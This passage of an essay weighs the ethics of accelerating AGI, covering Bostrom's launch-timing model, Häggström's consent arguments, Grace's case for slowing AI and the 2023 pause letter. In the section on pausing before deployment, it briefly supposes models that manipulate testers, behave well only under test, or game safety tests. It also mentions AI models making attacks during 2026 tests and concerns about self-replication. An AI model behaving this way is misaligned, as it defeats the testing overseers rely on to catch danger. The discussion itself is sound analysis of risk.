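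Mechanize can consistently claim that AGI is inevitable and that its own work could bring it sooner, but the second claim gives up most of the defence that inevitability seemed to provide. The people who fear AGI mainly want time to learn how to align it. If Mechanize can bring the date forward, it can take away some of that time, and it is as responsible for that loss as for any cures that come sooner. The founders also say that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever we do, but their critics worry that superintelligence will arrive before reliable alignment, in which case it won't help that alignment was also on its way.

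They could argue instead that one firm barely changes the date. Bell and Gray filed for the telephone within hours of each other, and the first two jet engines ran within about a month of each other. Suppose Mechanize brings AGI forward by a week. On the generous assumption above, this saves a little over a million people who would have died waiting. But if a year of research lowers the risk by two percentage points, as in the invented example of the careful lab, losing a week of it adds about three million expected deaths. If Mechanize brings AGI forward by only a day, both figures shrink in proportion, and the expected deaths still exceed the lives saved. The firm's small influence therefore makes its choice less important, but doesn't make a harmful choice harmless.

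Google acted as if Mechanize made a difference. A price of $1.5 billion for 35 people would come to more than $40 million each, and nobody offers that for work that someone else will soon do just as well. But Google was paying to catch up with its rivals, which doesn't necessarily bring AGI nearer for everyone, though it might if the rivals respond by going faster.

### Is it worse to build with a clear conscience?

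Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, helps companies build AI systems and isn't scared of them. By contrast, Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, which builds such systems, called it "inherently very scary" that what goes on inside them is too complex for anyone to fully explain or predict. He wrote this in a preamble to the speech he printed as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025).

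We usually blame people more for a danger they knew about. A driver who sets off knowing that his brakes are failing is reckless, while one who believes they are fine is at worst careless about checking. By this standard, a builder who is alarmed about AGI is more to blame than one who is not. Clark can still argue that Anthropic makes the total risk lower than it would otherwise be, and if that is true, he has done nothing wrong. But his defence depends on that claim being true, while Barnett's requires only that he was reasonable in thinking the danger was low.

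Much therefore depends on how the founders came to their belief. One commenter on the launch distinguished people who know their work is harmful and do it for the money, people who have talked themselves into thinking it harmless, and people who reached that conclusion honestly. The commenter thought the last description fitted best, since all three men had doubted the standard arguments for a while before they had a company that could profit from those doubts. I agree that they started out honestly. Kulveit worries that once people have staked their careers and fortunes on automating everything, their minds "will work really hard to not see the choice". Anyone with shares in Anthropic faces the same pressure, but Anthropic's staff at least begin from the view that something could go terribly wrong.

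A company that fears AI has a reason to pay for safety research and to warn governments, and Anthropic does both. The founders of Mechanize see little need for either. If the danger is real, it may be better for AI to be built by people who recognize it, even though they are more to blame for going ahead. Whether to hope that a company fails depends on how it affects the risk, and an honest mistake can raise the risk as much as a cynical decision.

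One advantage of open acceleration is that it is easier to oppose. Mechanize's founders said what they wanted and why, so donors could withdraw, critics could answer, and engineers who disagreed could turn down jobs. A company that calls AI terrifying while selling more of it every month is harder to argue with, because it has already agreed with most of what its critics say.

The critic at the Cosmos Institute accuses Barnett and his co-founders of using inevitability to excuse people who speed up harmful technologies. They don't quite say this, and they don't currently need to, because they think the technology will do far more good than harm. If they changed their minds about the risk, they would need the excuse, but it would fail because they admit that the technology's arrival date can change.

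## Bostrom's launch-date calculation and Häggström's taxi driver

Mechanize's founders want to hurry partly because people will die while they wait for the cures that AI might bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Nick Bostrom turned this concern into a calculation of which launch date would give the people now alive the most good years of life. On many assumptions, his answer is soon. Six months earlier, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström had asked who may gamble with other people's lives and concluded that the AI companies may not.

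Bostrom and Häggström both think that superintelligence could kill everyone, and Häggström recommends Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger as a classic. But in *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom's new paper, Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of speed, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### What people lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and about five million children under five die every year. Sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths, and AI might bring it much sooner.

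One writer who wants AI development to slow down a lot has made this case better than most accelerationists. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI systems able to do their work could add the equivalent of hundreds of millions more. Someone who expects a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore think it might come within a few years of such systems. The writer's own grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI was perhaps their best chance of living much longer. The writer still wanted slower development, because nobody could undo a catastrophe. A reader who had thought about the question while their wife was dying came to the same conclusion.

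The benefits might come more slowly than this suggests. Scientists designed the covid vaccines very quickly, but people then had to wait for trials and manufacturing. Many people also die of curable diseases because they can't afford treatment. But even if AI prevented only half of all deaths, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths. People who favour a pause have to accept those deaths, and the more honest ones acknowledge this.

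### The 97% figure

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation for severe heart disease, which the patient will still have if they refuse surgery. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which many writers have used, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play.

He takes the person-affecting view, so only existing people count. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, new medicine will hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy when

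(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The break-even risk is so high mostly because the assumed payoff is 35 times what is at stake. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the break-even risk would be 33%. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, and that he had picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". The calculation also compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want a pause hope to build superintelligence later, when it is safer, so the useful question is how long to wait.

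### How long to wait

Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom spreads everyone's 40 remaining years evenly, so 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk is now 20%, another year of research lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die in that year, and four in five of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived the launch and lived for centuries. The gain and the loss cancel at this level of risk, so waiting is better only when the risk is higher.

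His exact formula, in which r is the yearly rate at which research shrinks the risk, is

risk at the best launch date = (death rate before launch − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before launch + r).

With these figures, the best plan is to launch once the risk is just under 19% or lower. If the risk starts at 50%, that means waiting 9.4 years for it to fall that far. If it starts at 5%, that means launching at once.

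Bostrom then adds complications such as discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, distant centuries lose most of their value, while the years people already expect to live keep more of theirs. That leaves less to gain from a launch and nearly as much to lose, so the best date moves later.

Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, each year of waiting is lived at half the quality, so the launch date moves earlier. This effect is limited, because once the new life is attractive enough, only the chance of reaching it matters.

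Finally, most people value an extra ten years less if they already expect to live a thousand. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. When Bostrom allows for this, using a typical figure from health economics, the launch date moves later again.

The table shows how Bostrom's results change as he adds complications one by one, assuming safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The columns give the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today.

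| What the model includes | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | at once | at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| Discounting at 3% | at once | at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years | 17.8 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | at once | at once | at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years | 13.2 years |
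| Diminishing value of extra years | at once | at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years | 14.4 years |

In the bottom line, anyone who starts with a risk of 20% or higher launches when it is still between 18% and 22%, so waits of ten years or more are less cautious than they may look. For eight billion people, a 20% risk means 1.6 billion expected deaths.

The death toll from waiting is also too high in these figures. If 2.5% of people died each year, 200 million would die in the first year of a delay. The real toll is about 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the population. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, but Bostrom spreads deaths evenly, which moves many of theirs into the next few years. If we put the real death rate into his formula and include only safety progress, the risk at the best launch date falls from 19% to about 6%. From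 a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is then around ten years instead of eight months. The correction matters less in the fuller versions, where the best date depends more on impatience for a better life. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, it lengthens the best wait from zero to a little over two years.

### Who gains from an early launch

People of different ages should want different launch dates. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone. Unless she is impatient for a better life, she loses nothing by waiting until she starts to age, while the risk keeps falling. By the same formula, someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should accept a launch at a risk of nearly 50%.

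Bostrom thinks this conflict strengthens the case for speed. Many moral theories give extra weight to helping the worst off. The old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Giving their interests extra weight therefore moves the best launch date earlier, though he doesn't calculate by how much.

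Bostrom considers one view that would move the launch date much later. On this view, a life is complete at about seventy, and extra years add little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the full life they now expect. Bostrom replies that people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people rarely share the view. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

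It is less clear that the poor would gain. Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the long life, and one reader asked what happens if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires do. Their extra centuries would raise humanity's average life expectancy by less than five hours.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far the calculation has assumed steady progress in safety research. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest after somebody has built AGI and before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then examine the real system, try to make it fail and use its abilities in their own work. In his scenarios the risk then falls at 70% a year for nearly four months, at 25% a year for the next twelve months, and more slowly after that. The risk falls by almost half over those sixteen months. At 5% a year, the rate he assumes before AGI in some scenarios, the same reduction would take more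 than twelve years.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If people could choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan would be to have it immediately and then delay its launch by 1.3 years.

The rates in these scenarios are guesses, and much of the advice depends on them. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its weaker predecessors, but nobody has measured how much more. They also have to study it without letting it do harm. Häggström points out that a company must run a model internally before it can test it, so a manipulative model could start with the testers. A clever enough model might also behave well only during tests. In Bostrom's version with safety tests, a system with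 a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time, which leaves out a system that is dangerous because it can game the tests. The attacks that AI models made during tests in summer 2026 are another reason to doubt that the pause between building a system and deploying it will be safe.

The plan also requires someone to stop on arrival, as Ben Goertzel's plan did in 2010. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says such leads now last a few months, while the best pause in many of his scenarios is 1.3 years. Going faster beforehand may also shorten the lead if it makes rivals hurry.

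A longer pause would probably need government action, and Bostrom fears governments would handle it badly. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He lists more than a dozen such dangers but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

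### What the calculation leaves out

On LessWrong, the main complaint was that Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to future generations. A commenter pointed out that any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way and risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He compares a sensible morality to a parliament of several theories, and he wanted to work out what one of them implies. His earlier work did the same for the opposite view, including a 2003 paper that made the longtermist case for accepting long delays.

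Giving even modest weight to the future changes the result a lot. One commenter reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and the same rate of safety progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120. By Bostrom's formula, the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. With the real death rate, a wait that long would hardly be a sacrifice.

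In reply to a similar point, Bostrom said that people want their children to have long lives, which favours waiting, but also want their parents to live, which favours launching sooner. This is a fair answer about families, but it doesn't cover people who simply want humanity to continue, whose concerns he says a different analysis would have to address.

The rate of safety progress matters just as much, and Bostrom's figures for it are assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and the simplest timing model, the best plan is to launch at once if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, to wait 9.4 years if it removes 10%, and to wait 3.9 years if it removes 50%. Slow progress favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk so little. So if only present people count and success gives them 1,400 years of life, someone who thinks alignment research is nearly hopeless should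 launch at once, despite a 50% chance that everyone dies. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the assumptions.

The formula also implies that if a discovery halves the risk from 80% to 40%, the best launch date comes about six and a half years sooner. The risk on that date is still 19%, so the discovery makes the launch earlier without making it safer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because people who care mainly about their own survival should accept riskier gambles. Binder's model compares the risk from AI with the other dangers to humanity as a whole, rather than with everyone's ordinary chance of dying, and on that basis a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

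If medicine improved without superintelligence, fewer people would die waiting for it. Bostrom agrees, and gives the example of a treatment that we could confidently expect to slow ageing by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive would live to see the launch. One commenter complained that he models this possibility but never asks how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow and that the treatments might be too expensive to reach most people, though AI short of superintelligence might speed things up. If he is right about such AI, a society could use the AI it already has for medicine and put off building superintelligence. His calculation gives anyone who wants that delay a good reason to fund research on ageing.

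The basic model also has only two outcomes, a long life and a quick death. Another reader feared that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than dying. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive. His tables include neither possibility, though either could change the best launch date.

Jan Kulveit predicted that people would remember the surgery analogy and the slogan but forget the assumptions, and Bostrom said this was plausible. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared the abstract with the blog's readers that February. The abstract mentions the person-affecting view, but few people outside philosophy will realize from this phrase that the analysis leaves out future generations.

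### The taxi driver

Häggström asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members as it approaches a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so anyone sane would say no.

He then compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. The release would give many millions of customers a useful product, but it carried some chance of an AI able and inclined to take control of the world. The passengers know the odds of a crash, but nobody has a reliable figure for the AI risk. Far more is at stake in Altman's decision, since the product would do much more good than saving five minutes, and a disaster would kill eight billion people instead of four. The driver also asked his passengers,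 while Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

He is right about the missing odds and the missing question. The size of the stakes is less clear, because the benefits grow too, and Bostrom would say that five minutes is too small a benefit for the comparison. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. Jumping is then much easier to defend and may even be best. But the driver still has to ask the others, who are healthy and could get out and wait.

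OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. This is some evidence that the risk from that model was low, but it doesn't show that the decision to release it was acceptable, just as a safe landing wouldn't excuse the driver. Häggström puts "current risk levels" well into double-digit percentages, but he doesn't say how much of this comes from one release and how much from the whole race towards superintelligence. The figure is hard to believe for GPT-5 alone, though some of the builders have given estimates at least as high for the whole race.

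Häggström admits that some risks are too small to worry about. He would let the driver try a manoeuvre with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of killing everyone, because crossing a street is more dangerous. It is much harder to say where the limit should be. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which seems a lot for one product, but he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Like Bostrom, he leaves out future generations. He has come to think of them as an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030.

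Computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us name the highest risk of extinction we would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He calls it a "Faust parameter", and his own is 2%. Häggström doesn't give a number, but warns against applying one to each release separately. If every new model from every company carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Any acceptable limit therefore has to cover all the companies together, and no single company can ensure the others stay within it.

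He thinks the developers should have to show beforehand that the risk is small. The first atomic test, in 1945, is a partial precedent. Before it, physicists on the Manhattan Project looked into whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but a report on the question called for more work, and the test had gone ahead without it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and that the risks needed further research. It released the model anyway, without the kind of theory the physicists had of what they were setting off.

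### Can billions of people consent?

Kulveit objected that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent and lets a planner decide when everyone should have the operation. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone else can still help by working out the odds. His reply defends the calculation, but leaves open who the patient is when everyone has the operation at once.

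Another commenter pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everybody dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the outcomes are equally good, and that some people also object to such unequal results. Both answers are reasonable, but both imply that a good average isn't enough to make an act permissible.

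Häggström admits that medicine's rule of informed consent can't apply directly. If every person on Earth had to agree, one refusal could stop any project that affected everybody, and the technological progress that made the world rich would end. If some people could not refuse, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks we shouldn't call it informed consent. We also can't assume that everyone would agree if they understood the odds. Under Bostrom's own formula, the healthy 20-year-old would want to wait, while a very sick person would want to go ahead.

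A pause has the same difficulty, because the very sick person hasn't agreed to it either. On a related LessWrong thread, one commenter compared regulators who delay AI to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. That would be a good comparison if the treatment endangered only the patient. A dying woman may take an untested drug, but she may not make her neighbours take it too. She may still die because they refuse, and any decent decision would have to take that into account.

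Häggström would replace individual consent with democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and in 2025 he saw nothing like that. He cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race, but answering a poll doesn't commit anyone to accept the losses a delay would cause. A national vote would also cover too few people, since the leading companies are in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. An international agreement could represent many more, though some of the governments that signed it would not be elected. Voters can usually reverse a bad decision at the next election, but they couldn't reverse one that led to extinction.

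A law could at least take the decision away from the people who profit from it. It could limit the total risk, require the developer to prove before each release that it meets the limit, and have inspectors the company doesn't pay judge the proof. This works for dangerous drugs and reactors partly because regulators insist on risks far below 1%, and because an accident leaves most people alive to change the rules. No company has shown that superintelligence would meet such a standard.

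Compensation normally comes after the harm, but here nobody would be left to pay or receive it, so the builders would have to pay in advance. If, to use invented figures, people would accept a 1% risk of death for $10,000 each, the bill for eight billion people would be $80 trillion, well over half of the world's annual economic output. The companies don't have that much money, but they could offer everyone a legally binding share of whatever superintelligence produces. This would also answer the worry that only the rich will get the extra centuries of life. It would still not be consent, because people who think the price too low would have to take the risk anyway.

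## From "Let's think about slowing down AI" to the pause letter

Bostrom calculated how long people should want to wait for superintelligence, and Häggström argued that the companies have no right to hurry. Neither said much about how to make every developer wait. For years, many people who feared AGI hardly discussed how to do this. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, complained about this in December 2022. Three months later, more than a thousand people signed a public letter demanding a pause.

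### An option that people dismissed

Grace wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the people around her who worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI down, though most agreed that they shouldn't speed it up. By her account, they had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, and when that proved too hard, they still rejected a slowdown because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She thought this was a double standard. Persuading the world to hold back would be very difficult, but so is building a machine that could safely take over the world before anyone builds a dangerous one.

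Grace tentatively answered that a slowdown would "probably" be good, but she did not claim to have shown this. Her main point was that people should think about it. She used "slowing down" broadly, to cover less money for AI in general, a shift towards safer research, and a refusal to build certain systems until people can be confident that they are safe. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that these are very different policies and that people were already working on many of them. Grace had partly granted this. Her complaint was that hardly anyone was trying to slow AI directly and immediately, and she admitted that she knew only her own corner of a large community.

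Katja Grace thought some of the reluctance to slow AI came from feelings more than arguments. People who love technology don't like to sound like Luddites, and opposing a friend's project feels hostile. The idea of slowing AI also makes people think of sabotage or terrorism, when it could just as well mean asking the labs to agree on when they would pause.

Grace listed many cases of people holding back a useful technology, which others had assumed would be unheard of. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Worries about safety or ethics have also slowed nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. Even a technology that nobody opposes can be delayed. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until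 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that economic forces push technology forward less strongly than people assume.

The vaccine case shows that caution can hold back something valuable for decades, and how much harm a mistake can do, since a vaccine might have saved many of those who died. Penicillin is weaker evidence about AI, because companies were not racing to develop it in 1930. Matthew Barnett, whom Grace thanked for discussing the essay, later argued, together with his co-founders at Mechanize, that the cloning case is too recent to prove much.

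### Arms race or suicide race?

Many people reject restraint because they expect a rival to carry on. Grace replied that such people are too quick to call this an arms race, because the winner may be the AI. She compared three simple games.

In an ordinary arms race, two players each own goods worth ten units. Weapons cost one unit, and a player who builds them alone takes everything the other has. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In a "suicide race", both players lose everything if either one builds, so neither ever has a reason to build.

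Her third game is halfway between these. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. Otherwise the result is the same as in the ordinary arms race. The table gives your average gain or loss.

| | The rival builds | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You wait | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best move is now to do whatever the other does. If both are waiting, neither gains by starting, so two players who can talk and believe each other can agree to wait.

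With Grace's payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never is if it is above 90%. But under these payoffs, extinction is no worse than losing everything to the rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, starting the race is a mistake once the risk is above about 8%. Joining a race that the rival has already started can still be the better choice at much higher risks, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. In reality, competitors make each other hurry, which adds danger. With the harsher payoffs and a 50% risk from the rival alone, joining is a mistake if it raises that risk by more than four percentage points.

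A commenter on LessWrong objected that policymakers and AI researchers see larger benefits in AI than Grace's payoffs suggest, and fear each other more. The commenter argued that a government that puts the risk at 2% will behave as if it were in an ordinary arms race, even if the real figure is 50%. Grace answers that people can learn, and that the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty because everyone knows it would be bad for them. She had found it easy to talk to strangers about AI risk, and some, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago, were already worried. She also cited a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. That is about the level at which starting the race stops being worthwhile under the harsher payoffs, but far below the 45% in her own game.

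Max Tegmark later used the same phrase. A comment on *The case for halting AI development* quotes him as saying "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". The slogan leaves out the game between those two, which most people worried about AI think we are in.

### Overhang

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, gave two general reasons for doubting that a slowdown would help. One was overhang, the unused chips and methods that build up during a pause and could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

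In this example, the supply of AI chips doubles every year, and developers use all of them to train the largest model they can. Today's largest model uses 100,000 chips, and a model that used 800,000 would be dangerous. The table shows how many chips the largest model uses each year in four invented cases.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,600,000 |
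| Two-year pause | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Two-year pause with slower chip production | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Four-year pause | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,600,000 |

During the ordinary two-year pause, factories keep making chips, which pile up unused. When the pause ends, developers use them all at once, and the dangerous model arrives in year 3, as it would have without the pause. The pause makes things slightly worse because nobody has built the 200,000-chip model, which might have taught researchers something or misbehaved badly enough to serve as a warning.

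For this to happen, chip makers must keep expanding at full speed even though their biggest customers can't use the extra chips for larger models. If supply grows by only about 40% a year during the pause, the dangerous model arrives a year later. Developers must also be able to quadruple the size of their models in one step, without the experience of building the sizes in between, and the rules must allow it. A government could prevent the jump by raising the limit gradually.

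The four-year pause gains a year, but the first model after it uses sixteen times as many chips as the last one before it and is well past the danger point. If a year of preparation removes two percentage points of risk, as in the example of the careful lab, a jump that adds two points or more cancels the benefit. Nobody knows how much risk such a jump would add.

A six-month pause would cause little overhang, because with supply doubling every year, the next model could use only about 1.4 times as many chips as the last. Overhang is a better objection to a long pause, although a long pause also gives chip makers more time to cut production. Better methods are harder to control than chips, because researchers can develop them on small models during the pause and nobody can count them. A years-long pause would therefore have to restrict some research as well, or keep lowering the limit on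 chips. Grace thought the argument that faster progress now is smoother and safer could go either way, and did not try to settle it.

### Careful developers, safety research and goodwill

Shah's other general reason was that a slowdown may mostly restrain the more careful developers. In his example, the public demands limits on companies building AGI, which have safety teams, but a rival that dismisses AGI as fantasy and says it is only making powerful tools might escape the limits. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose objections Grace set out to answer, had made a similar point about countries. He argued that campaigners would mostly slow the United States, so less careful people elsewhere might build AGI first.

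A law could close Shah's loophole by limiting computing power, whatever a company says it is making. Voluntary restraint can't do this, so the objection is strongest against a company that stops alone. Grace argued that racing may be a mistake even then. In one of her models, a careful developer faces a rival that does no safety work. An unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of the careful developer's safety work also benefits the rival. The careful developer should then put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, though most people would guess that it should race. Making the rival's AI safer is worth more than beating it, provided the rival uses the research. Grace didn't think the model was very good, but she thought it was better than the intuitions that lead people to race.

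She also disliked the word "we" in these arguments. If the United States would slow down but for its fear of China, then China could propose that both slow down, and somebody could tell the Chinese so. (Trying to slow only China, as the US does with its limits on chip sales, is a different strategy.)

Another objection is that safety researchers need advanced models, as Anthropic's founders argued. If alignment research slows down as much as everything else, a pause achieves much less. It would still give governments and the public more time to understand AI, as one writer on LessWrong pointed out. A pause in training larger models also leaves the existing ones available for study. In 2023 nobody could explain in detail how GPT-4 worked, so researchers would have had plenty to do during a six-month pause, though it is less clear that they could make good use of a thirty-year one.

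Some people feared that campaigning for a slowdown would use up political goodwill. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected such a campaign to fail because everyone likes jobs and cures, and to make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and have no right to endanger it. She granted that the labs might punish their critics, but didn't think the criticism should be called a betrayal. Byrnes's fear now looks exaggerated, since three DeepMind researchers were among the prominent signatories of the pause letter. Shah's reason for not campaigning was more modest and personal. He had limited time and preferred to spend it on alignment. That reason doesn't apply to a politician or campaigner who couldn't do alignment research anyway.

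Finally, other dangers continue while people wait for AGI. In 2015 Nick Beckstead argued that advanced AI could help to prevent other global catastrophes, so its earlier arrival would leave the world exposed to them for less time. Grace gave this argument only a footnote, because she hadn't heard it recently. If nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity each year, and aligned AGI would eliminate that risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Most people who favour a pause expect a much larger reduction from a year. But someone who puts AI risk at 5%, and thinks a year of research would remove a hundredth of that risk, would expect a reduction of only 0.05 points and should not want the delay.

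### The demand for six months

The idea became a public demand on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark heads, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and the labs would work on making existing systems safer and easier to understand.

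Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Olle Häggström and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. At least four people whom Grace had thanked in her essay also signed, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director. This suggests that the essay's readers and the letter's organisers had been in contact, but it doesn't show that the essay led to the letter. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures.

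The Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Accused of spreading hype about AGI, it conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AGI would arrive, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. Others thought it was neglecting present harms, such as discrimination, and it replied that it was working on those too. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

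But a pause too short to let rivals catch up is probably also too short to make AI safe. The institute admitted that its wider proposals would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would help create the political will for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In an essay for *Time* a week later, he wrote that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take thirty years.

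Other readers suspected that some signatories were behind in AI and wanted time to catch up. This suspicion gained some support in July, when Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

### What came of it

Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, reported a year later that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure to train larger models. Sam Altman had said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so OpenAI may have unintentionally complied with part of the demand for a while.

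In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. His main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many feared being called Luddites. By that measure the letter succeeded, since politicians held hearings and polls showed that most Americans wanted some kind of slowdown. But this test is easier than the one in the letter, and it lets the institute claim success even though no lab did what the letter asked.

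Some signatories were less satisfied, including psychologist Gary Marcus, who complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre could cite President Biden's order that developers share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act. The letter was only partly responsible for these measures, because the EU had been working on its law since 2021. None of them required a lab to stop training larger models, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025.

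The change among people who already feared AGI was probably larger. A later reviewer on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers discuss their work, guessed that Grace's essay had been very influential, and recalled that slowing AI became a much more common goal around the time it appeared. The reviewer agreed with most of her arguments but disliked much of the campaigning that followed. The reviewer wrote that technological progress has done so much for humanity that anyone who wants to stop a technology needs an unusually good reason. Complaints about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation don't meet that standard, because similar complaints would count against many useful inventions.

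The reviewer nonetheless thought it was probably right to work with people who have these other concerns, and worried mainly that campaigners would confuse their allies' beliefs with their own. The pause letter shows how easily this can happen. Its signatories first ask whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate all the jobs, and later ask whether we should risk losing control of civilisation. This brings in more supporters, but they want different things. Someone who signs to protect jobs may keep opposing AI after researchers have made it safe, or may accept a dangerous AI if the government promises generous benefits.

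### A prohibition with conditions

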